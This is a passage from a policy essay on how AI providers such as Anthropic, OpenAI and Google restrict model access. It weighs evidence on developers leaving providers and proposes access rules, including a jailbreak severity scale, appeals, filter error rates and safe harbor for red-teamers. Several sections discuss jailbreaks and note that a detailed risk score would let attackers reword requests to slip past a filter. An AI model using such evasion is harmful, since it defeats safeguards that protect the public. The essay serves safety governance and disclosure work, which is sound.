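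Ramp blamed the price. Fable cost about twice as much as Sol and, judging by the figures, about twice as much per token as the average for Anthropic's other models. But Ramp's data can't rule out the filters or the storage rule, which had already led some businesses to decline the model. Spending records don't show whether a business avoided Fable because it was too expensive or because the business refused to let Anthropic store its conversations.

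Later versions don't help separate the causes, because Anthropic loosened the filters, restored zero retention for eligible customers and lowered the price within a few months. Any of these changes could have caused a recovery in Fable's share.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to investor documents that Fortune (2026) described. The client block and the end of OpenClaw coverage both came during this growth. Revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that monthly revenue hardly grew between July and September.

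The slowdown followed the June disputes, but prices were also falling. By Ramp's measure, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. At the September price, a provider has to sell about 70% more tokens than in March to earn the same revenue. OpenAI also fell short of investors' expectations. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (吕, 2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September, when the market had expected nearly $70 billion. The two companies had different access rules but similar trouble, which points to a shared cause such as price.

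Revenue is also a poor measure of how small developers behave. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers and the largest 10 bring in 80% of its revenue. If 100 of the other 990 left, revenue would fall by about 2%. Investors might never notice if the ten-person firm that checks hospital software and every firm like it left.

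These figures also don't show whether foreign customers drifted toward models made in their own countries, a concern Fortune (2026) raised in June during the withdrawal. Ramp covers American businesses, and Anthropic's quarterly totals don't show where customers are. The forecasting company FutureSearch expected the order to delay Anthropic's stock market listing mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose the risk to investors, not because demand would fall.

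### What routing services show

Many commentators check OpenRouter's public rankings for signs that developers are leaving. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models from one account. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that the share of tracked tokens going to Chinese laboratories with open-weight models rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to April 2026.

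That year includes the January block, but the shift began long before it. Total traffic also grew elevenfold, so a provider whose share fell from 40% to 10% would still have handled almost three times as many tokens. Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. Codesota noted that tokens from premium providers can cost 10 to 30 times as much. If open models handled 60% of the tokens and closed models cost 20 times as much per token, closed models would still account for about 93% of spending.

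Dataconomy reported that free promotions in developer tools had raised the token volume of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, which further distorted the counts. OpenRouter also handles only 1–2% of the world's language model traffic, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), and attracts people who already favor open models.

OpenRouter's rankings are especially unsuited to measuring the effect of the client block. A developer who replaced a Claude plan with a ChatGPT plan in OpenCode would have left Anthropic without appearing in the rankings. A developer who began paying for Claude by the token through OpenRouter would count as a gain for Anthropic, even if the block had made them just as angry.

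David Heinemeier Hansson may be one developer whom restrictions drove away. He had called the January block hostile to customers, and by mid-February he was using the Chinese model Kimi K2 for daily work. However, TBPN Digest presented the switch as part of a move toward cheaper models, so the block may not have been the reason.

### Keeping a second provider

Businesses mostly add providers instead of replacing them. In January, about 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had risen from 8% to 16% in a year. Several Fortune 500 executives said in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) that they didn't want to commit to one model while the technology was changing so fast.

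Okta, which manages employee logins, found the same habit in data from more than 20,000 organizations. By June 2026, most used more than one AI platform, and the share relying on a single provider had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May. Okta's records don't include reasons, so they can't show whether the withdrawal of Fable 5 contributed to the drop, and companies were already moving away from single providers. Okta also leaves out models that companies reach through cloud services, which is how many developers use them. It defines a platform so broadly that a company with Microsoft 365 and Claude may count as having two providers. Okta also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a login service that works across platforms.

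Developers who already use a second provider can leave the first much more easily. If the hospital firm pays both Anthropic and OpenAI, it can move half its work to OpenAI in an afternoon without canceling either account. Ramp's adoption figures would not change, even though Anthropic would have lost half the firm's business. This kind of partial exit is probably the most likely response to an unpopular rule, and counts of paying customers don't measure it.

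Surveys could fill the gap, but only if they ask about trust in a model's provider separately from trust in its answers. Developers can have either without the other. For example, a developer may admire a model's answers but expect its provider to change the rules next month.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's data with large 2026 surveys, but none of the headline figures measures trust in a provider. McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and nearly nine in ten said yes. Its fieldwork ended on June 8, the day before Fable 5 launched. The US Census Bureau asked a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks, and only 19.8% had in the period ending May 3. Ramp found that 50.6% of its customers paid for AI in April,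 which suggests how unusual those customers are.

### Leaving for an open-weight model

Switching to an open-weight model is the most complete way to leave a closed provider, because the model's maker can't withdraw a copy that a developer has already downloaded. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that developers can also inspect such a model, adapt it and keep their data to themselves, while a closed provider can only promise privacy and access. By then, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. This shows strong demand for models that people can change, but not that those developers had left a closed provider.

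The evidence mostly suggests that developers switch for reasons other than access restrictions, though restrictions are a plausible reason. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Frustration with closed providers' rules isn't among the three reasons, but it overlaps with customization, because a company that wants to retrain a model freely also wants fewer rules about what it may do.

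Ramp's data fit a cost explanation. The share of AI-spending businesses that used platforms offering open models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, with no obvious jump after the withdrawal. These platforms also offer closed models, so the share using open models is lower. The businesses on these platforms were heavy AI users, with median spending of $248 per employee in June, against about $11 for the typical AI buyer. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic. They seem to be sending some of their work to cheaper models while continuing to use expensive ones.

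Open models can give developers leverage even if few customers switch to them. Patience (2026) argued in *Edition 15* that open models limit what closed providers can charge. The same reasoning might apply to access rules, since a provider has to be more careful with customers who have a decent alternative. However, a price cut is much easier to observe than a restriction that a provider chose not to impose.

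The main drawback of leaving for an open-weight model is lower capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap for cybersecurity in October.

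The cybersecurity gap matters most to the hospital firm, but the firm would lose less than the full gap by switching to an open model. When Fable's filter blocks a security request, Opus 4.8, which was already on sale in June, answers instead. In October, an open model six or seven months behind would roughly match the best closed models of March or April, and perhaps come close to Opus 4.8. Restrictions therefore make switching least harmful for the work they cover. If Anthropic approves the firm for Mythos, the firm would again face the full gap if it switched.

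The firm would also have to run the model itself or pay someone to host it. Hospitals might refuse a Chinese model on security grounds, and the House chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American model would avoid that objection but is further behind.

### Who got a rule changed by complaining?

Complaints produced quicker and clearer results than departures. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible a day after researchers and developers protested. Most of the protesters probably brought in little revenue, but Anthropic needed the good opinion of some of them. It also gave up little by making the change, because the limit on AI research stayed in place.

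Large customers won more when they objected to the 30-day storage rule. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public.

Subscribers who complained about the client blocks got suspended accounts back, but Anthropic and Google kept the rules, which would have been expensive to drop. Many of the subscribers also wanted Anthropic's model, not its coding tool, and would have lost the model by leaving.

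Hirschman's theory helps explain the difference, because a complaint is more effective when the person making it could credibly leave. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, losing one of the largest ten would cost the provider about 8% of its revenue, four times as much as losing 100 small ones. The hospital firm is unlikely to change a rule by threatening to cancel, so it would do better to join a public protest, preferably about a rule that the provider can change cheaply.

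### What data would settle the question?

The public evidence can't establish how many developers left because of restrictions. It makes it unlikely that American businesses left in large numbers in 2026, but it could easily miss thousands of individuals, foreign customers and firms that moved only part of their work. Anthropic imposed its strictest rules while selling some of the best models available, so customers might react differently to a provider with average models.

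Providers could produce much better evidence from their own records. A filter or account monitor that scores each case for risk restricts those above a threshold, and customers just above the threshold are probably very similar to those just below it. If the customers just above it spent noticeably less than those just below it three months later, the restriction would be the likely cause. Providers could publish this comparison separately for individuals, small firms and large companies without identifying anyone.

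The withdrawal of Fable 5 offers another comparison. Usage data from OpenRouter or a similar service could show which models Fable's users chose on June 13 and how many returned in July. Because Fable had been available for only three days, the data would show more about how easily developers switch models than about how they react to losing one they rely on.

A survey would still have to establish why developers move work away from a provider. It could ask whether they had moved any in the past six months, how much, and whether the main cause was price, quality, outages, data storage or access rules. The sample would need to include developers who had canceled, because a provider's survey of its current customers would miss them.

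## What would a consistent access policy contain?

The developers who got rules changed in 2026 protested in large numbers or spent a lot of money. A ten-person firm that checks hospital software can't count on either, so it depends on what the provider has put in writing.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argued that leading AI companies had written too little about how they decide who gets access to their models. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define a trusted party. Meta's chief executive had said the company would stop releasing models openly if that came to seem irresponsible, but Meta published nothing about how it would decide.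 Kembery and Reed called such decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation".

### A procedure for access decisions

They proposed that each company adopt a Responsible Access Policy. In outline, the company would:

1. List the ways it could offer a model, such as chat, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) or a full download.
2. Test what the model can do in each of them, because fine-tuning may remove safeguards that hold up in chat.
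3. Describe the groups that might use it, including their goals, skill, time and money.
4. Put both lists in a grid and weigh the risks and benefits of each combination.
5. Run a closely monitored trial where the evidence is unclear.
6. Commit in advance to the conditions under which it will widen or withdraw access, and name who is accountable for the decision.
7. Publish a summary, including what would change the decision.

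Developers would gain most from the sixth step. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to release Mythos-level models once it had adequate safeguards, but it alone judged what was adequate. Under this procedure, it might have named a test and a passing score, and the hospital firm could have followed Anthropic's progress toward that score.

The procedure would require 90 assessments per model, because five forms of access and six groups of users make 30 combinations, and each would be checked for three kinds of danger. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November, so it would have to reuse most of its earlier results.

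A bigger weakness is that the procedure sorts people into groups but gives someone placed in the wrong group no way to contest the decision. A company could be right about small security firms in general but wrong about a particular one.

Safety frameworks have adopted only some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks that month and found almost no independent oversight and no clear statement of who had the final say. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks by July and credited Anthropic with committing to outside audits, but some frameworks still lacked numerical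 thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority.

The most detailed access criteria are now on the help pages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification programs. These pages describe who counts as trusted, which fills part of the gap that Kembery and Reed found, but a company can edit a help page within hours.

### Narrower access for stronger models

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which fewer people get access as models become more capable.

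| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | None required |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Identity and usage |
| 3 | The most powerful and consequential work | Vetted organizations with a suitable purpose | Full logs |

Four things determine a system's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious its field is, and its declared use and safety record. The highest result counts:

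tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A system that scores 2, 3, 2 and 1 belongs in tier 3, so a company can't get a powerful model into tier 1 by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also want an independent body to define the tiers, so that the company selling the model doesn't decide alone.

The rule is easy to apply, but it can be too strict. Systems that work for long periods with authority over outside actions move toward tier 3 even if they are only moderately capable. Many coding agents fit this description, yet a programmer who uses one to tidy up a website would hardly need vetting.

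It is also unclear which tier Claude Fable and Claude Mythos would belong in, because they are the same model with different safeguards. If the underlying model determines the tier, both belong in tier 3 and the public loses access to Fable. If the safeguards count, Fable might qualify for tier 2, but a serious jailbreak could move it to tier 3 overnight.

An independent security researcher who has spent ten years finding flaws in hospital software is a harder case. Tier 3 is for vetted organizations, which seems to exclude someone who works alone. But Toh and Jain also require access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in tiers 2 and 3, and they mention vetted researchers when they discuss tier 3.

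Whether a researcher qualifies may depend on what they attack. Someone who looks for weaknesses in the AI model itself is a red-teamer, but someone who uses the model to find weaknesses in hospital software may not count as one, even though hospitals could benefit more from that work. Toh and Jain don't explain how to join the protected class or contest a rejection.

A better rule would require evidence that a person without a company can supply, such as credit for finding published security flaws or written permission from a system's owner to test it. Anthropic already accepts recent credit for a published flaw as evidence from testing firms. A lone researcher has no colleagues to notice misuse, so the provider could reasonably ask for closer monitoring in return for access.

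### Eligibility and notice

A workable policy needs eight parts, starting with published eligibility rules. These let the hospital firm hire a second certified tester in the spring instead of discovering in the autumn that it needed one. Impostors can also use the rules to prepare matching documents, but the risk is small if the rules require evidence that is hard to fake, such as proof that a company is at least a year old, rather than a written description of its security work.

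Developers also need notice before a rule changes. Two weeks is too short for the hospital firm, but 60 days is enough. But if the new rule closes a dangerous gap, attackers can use the gap throughout the notice period. A provider should therefore give long notice of changes to prices or permitted software, and be able to skip notice in an emergency.

The policy has to define an emergency, or the exception will end up covering ordinary cases too. It should name who can declare an emergency and on what evidence, limit any emergency measure to the affected users or abilities, and end it after a fixed period (say, 14 days) unless the provider renews it with reasons. Anthropic's block on third-party clients in January 2026 wouldn't have qualified, because none of the reasons Anthropic gave required it to act without notice.

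### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The likeliest emergency is a new jailbreak, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
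- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily attackers can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If one point meant three times the danger, for example, two points would mean nine times. But a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

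Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and supposedly no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to the June export controls would also score zero or close to it, since weaker models found the same flaws. This result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of losing its best model. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, proposed a separate test a few days earlier that also gave low severity to abilities that are already available. That test also considers whether the jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself, a criterion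 that Anthropic's draft lacks.

If Anthropic's scale is used as an emergency trigger, developers cannot rely on a low score to rule out a suspension, because evaluators may raise the calculated level but never lower it. This rule prevents a company from lowering the score of a serious jailbreak, but anyone who wanted a suspension could argue that the formula underestimated the danger. The policy should at least require written reasons and a second evaluator for any increase.

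The scale also doesn't specify a response for most levels. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. CNAS listed possible responses, from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, and wanted the government to match them to the risk. As an illustration, a provider could combine the two proposals as follows.

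| Level | Response | What developers receive |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 or 1 | Fix in the next planned filter update | Ordinary notice |
| CJS-2 | Patch for the specific technique | A note the same day |
| CJS-3 | Stricter filter, or verified users only, for the affected work | Immediate notice and an end date |
| CJS-4 | Suspension of the affected ability, or of the model if nothing narrower works | Immediate notice, with reasons within a week |

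With such a table, the hospital firm could prepare for each level. The provider and the government would also need to use the same table, because a provider's promises don't bind the Commerce Department. CNAS therefore recommended a standing government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity.

Another difficulty is that capability gain depends on what other companies sell. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If attackers can cheaply get an ability from Grok, a Fable jailbreak that unlocks the same ability may score close to zero on capability gain. That score fairly measures the added harm, but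 it lets the least careful provider set the baseline. The review of twelve frameworks warned that standards could weaken everywhere if companies judge risk relative to competitors.

By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. The system is still a proposal, but *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

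### Reasons and appeals

For every block, the developer's software should receive a machine-readable reason that names the policy area and shows whether the request or the whole account caused the block. The hospital firm's program could then send a cybersecurity block to an employee and retry after a technical fault.

Reasons also give attackers feedback, so the amount of detail matters. An attacker would learn little from the label "cyber". A risk score would be much more useful to them, because they could reword a request repeatedly and keep each change that lowered the score.

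A reason is of limited use if nobody can correct a mistake, so the policy needs appeals with a deadline and a human reviewer. Appeals could take a lot of staff time. If a filter wrongly interrupts 4,000 out of a million sessions, 5% of those users appeal, and each appeal takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take a manageable 50 hours, but at a billion sessions they would take 50,000.

A large provider could reserve individual human review for decisions that affect a whole account, and promise an answer within a set time, such as five working days. Developers could submit individual blocked requests in batches, and the provider could report on the patterns across them. Reviewers will sometimes readmit an attacker, so the provider may want to monitor restored accounts more closely for a while.

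In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) suggested a stronger appeals process for people who report jailbreaks. An independent expert would review the company's severity grade. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would include every such case in its published statistics. The same process would suit developers whom a provider has excluded from a trusted access program, because the provider would still make the final decision, but the statistics would show how often it overruled experts.

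### Like cases and review dates

A consistent policy applies the same rule to similar cases. If two ten-person firms do the same work and supply the same evidence, both should get the model or neither should. This reduces safety somewhat, because a reviewer with a vague but correct suspicion about one firm can't act on it without finding a reason that would apply to others. The provider could keep some room for judgment by allowing exceptions and recording the reason for each.

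Restrictions also need review dates. In July, Anthropic blocked high-risk security work until it had better access controls, but it gave no date for deciding whether those controls were good enough. By December it had a verification program for such work, though the hospital firm couldn't have planned for that in July.

It would be safer to let a provider keep a restriction past its review date, if it publishes a new reason and a new date, than to have the restriction expire automatically. With automatic expiry, staff might have to loosen the restriction before they were ready, and attackers could wait for that date. This requirement is weak, but someone at the company would have to look at the rule again.

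### Error rates and audits

Providers should publish how often a filter blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones. Both rates should come from the same version of the filter and be reported separately for each field. The main danger is that publishing a high miss rate shows attackers where the filter is weak. A provider could delay publishing a figure until it has fixed the problem, as long as it tells an auditor immediately.

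Outsiders have begun to measure both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used. Developers can use such an index to compare providers, but its questions may not resemble their own work. A company could also train its filter to do well on the public questions.

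An auditor needs past decisions to see how a provider treats applicants, because these tests don't reveal it. The auditor could take 200 applications, remove the company names and sizes, and have somebody else decide them again. If the second reviewer reversed far more rejections of small firms than of large ones, the first reviewers had probably favored large firms. The auditor would hold sensitive information about security companies and so become another target for thieves.

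It isn't settled who would do this work. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could quickly agree on common labels and severity levels, but it would be a poor judge of complaints against its founders unless developers and independent experts had real power in it.

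### Does the law already require any of this?

The European Union has imposed similar duties on online marketplaces since July 2020. Under Regulation 2019/1150, a platform such as an app store must give the businesses that sell through it at least 15 days' notice of new terms, or more if they need time for technical changes. If it restricts or suspends a business, it must explain why by the time the measure takes effect. It must generally give 30 days' notice before ending the service entirely. All but small platforms must also provide a free internal complaints system.

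AI companies could copy the regulation's emergency exception, which lets a platform change its terms without the usual notice to deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger, such as fraud, malware or a data breach. A similar exception would let AI companies commit to advance notice and still respond quickly to security threats.

The regulation almost certainly doesn't cover ordinary AI APIs. It applies to services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers and start transactions with them. An AI provider sells model access to a developer, who finds customers without the provider's help. The hospital firm is even less likely to be covered because its customers aren't consumers. A shop inside a chatbot, where outside developers sell to the public, might be covered. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so it may not be a lasting basis for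 new rights.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the subject but requires less. Companies that make general-purpose models must give developers who build on them documentation about the models' abilities, limits and acceptable uses. This helps with the first part of an access policy, but the Act doesn't entitle a developer to a reason for a block or to an appeal.

### Protection for good-faith researchers

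People who test a model's safeguards need another kind of protection, because their work looks like an attack. Asking for harmful output breaks providers' usage policies, even if the researcher only wants to report that the model complied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who face legal risk, unclear reporting routes and broad nondisclosure agreements.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran programs that paid for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without permission, even after the company had fixed the problem. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 didn't pay, but anyone could report one without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing. Because biological risks are at least as serious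 as cybersecurity risks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspected that Anthropic had opened this program because of the pressure after the June suspension.

Google DeepMind excluded jailbreaks from its program for reporting security flaws and relied on feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

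*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and that they protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Both commitments are necessary because lawsuits are frightening but rare, while an automated system can close an account in seconds and end the research.

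Attackers could claim to be researchers, so the protection needs conditions. It could cover people who register beforehand, test only their own accounts, report serious findings promptly and keep dangerous details private until the provider has had time to fix the problem. The provider could still block their requests, but it would agree not to treat a registered test as proof of bad intent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. Software security has had one, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that center's process. FLARE-AI still depends on the AI companies choosing to respond.

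### How three providers compare

The table scores Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the eight parts, based on their published rules and their conduct in 2026. A dash means neither the rules nor the conduct gives a clear answer.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published eligibility rules | Yes, by tier for security work | Partly: clear ID rules, but some criteria are matters of judgment | Partly: some suspended users hadn't known the login rule |
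| Notice, with defined emergencies | Partly: 60 days for retirements, none for the client block | Partly: dated shutdown list, but late notices of rerouting | Partly: two weeks for previews, no warning of suspensions |
| Machine-readable reasons | Yes: five labels | Partly: an error code for cybersecurity | Yes: the Gemini API names a category |
| Appeals with a deadline and a human | Partly: a form for banned accounts, reapplication for others | Partly: some retries, but staff can't change ID results | Weak: users reported unanswered appeals |
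| Same rule for like cases | Partly: stated evidence, but large customers helped write the data terms | Partly: the GPT-5.6 preview required an account representative | Partly: readmitted all restricted users together |
| Review dates | None announced | None announced | — |
| Published error rates | Partly: several figures, no plain false-positive rate | Partly: how often models answer, not how often filters err | — |
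| Outside audit | Partly: outsiders test safeguards, not access decisions | Partly: the same | Partly: the same |

Anthropic scores highest, partly because it restricts the most and has had to explain more. A high score therefore doesn't mean a provider is easy to work with. A company with few restrictions could score badly and still rarely get in a developer's way.

All three are weakest on accountability after a decision. They explain much about who may apply and what a block looks like, but far less about how a rejected developer can get a timely answer from someone who can change the result. Of the missing parts, review dates would be the easiest to add, since they require no new technology and reveal nothing to attackers.

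### Which details can stay secret?

The main objection to detailed rules, that attackers will read them, doesn't apply to most of an access policy. An attacker learns nothing useful from the deadline for an appeal or the date of the next review. Anthropic made a version of this objection for its hidden safeguard, and it was right that immediate feedback helps people evade a filter, but most rules in an access policy provide no such feedback.

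Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Eligibility rules can meet this standard if they require evidence that is hard to fake. Filters can't fully meet it because they have no key, and someone who knew exactly what a filter blocked could write requests that narrowly avoided it.

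Providers can therefore keep some details private:

- the filter's exact thresholds and scores
- its training examples and unpublished test questions
- the patterns of behavior that make an account look suspicious
- the methods for spotting forged documents
- the wording of jailbreaks that they haven't fixed

An outside auditor should see every rule the provider keeps secret, because the provider could otherwise hide an unfair one among them. Developers can plan a product without seeing these rules, as long as they know which work the provider permits, what evidence it asks for, how much warning they will get and who will review a mistake.

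Giving even a short reason for a restriction could sometimes spoil an investigation. If a provider thinks an account belongs to a criminal group, it may want to watch the account before revealing its suspicion. The policy could let the provider delay giving the reason, for example by 30 days, with a senior employee's approval, and the provider could publish how often it does this.

A provider can usually explain a decision without exposing its methods. If an applicant's passport fails a hologram check, the provider can tell them, without mentioning the hologram, that it didn't accept the document, that they may send another, and that a person will review an appeal within five days.
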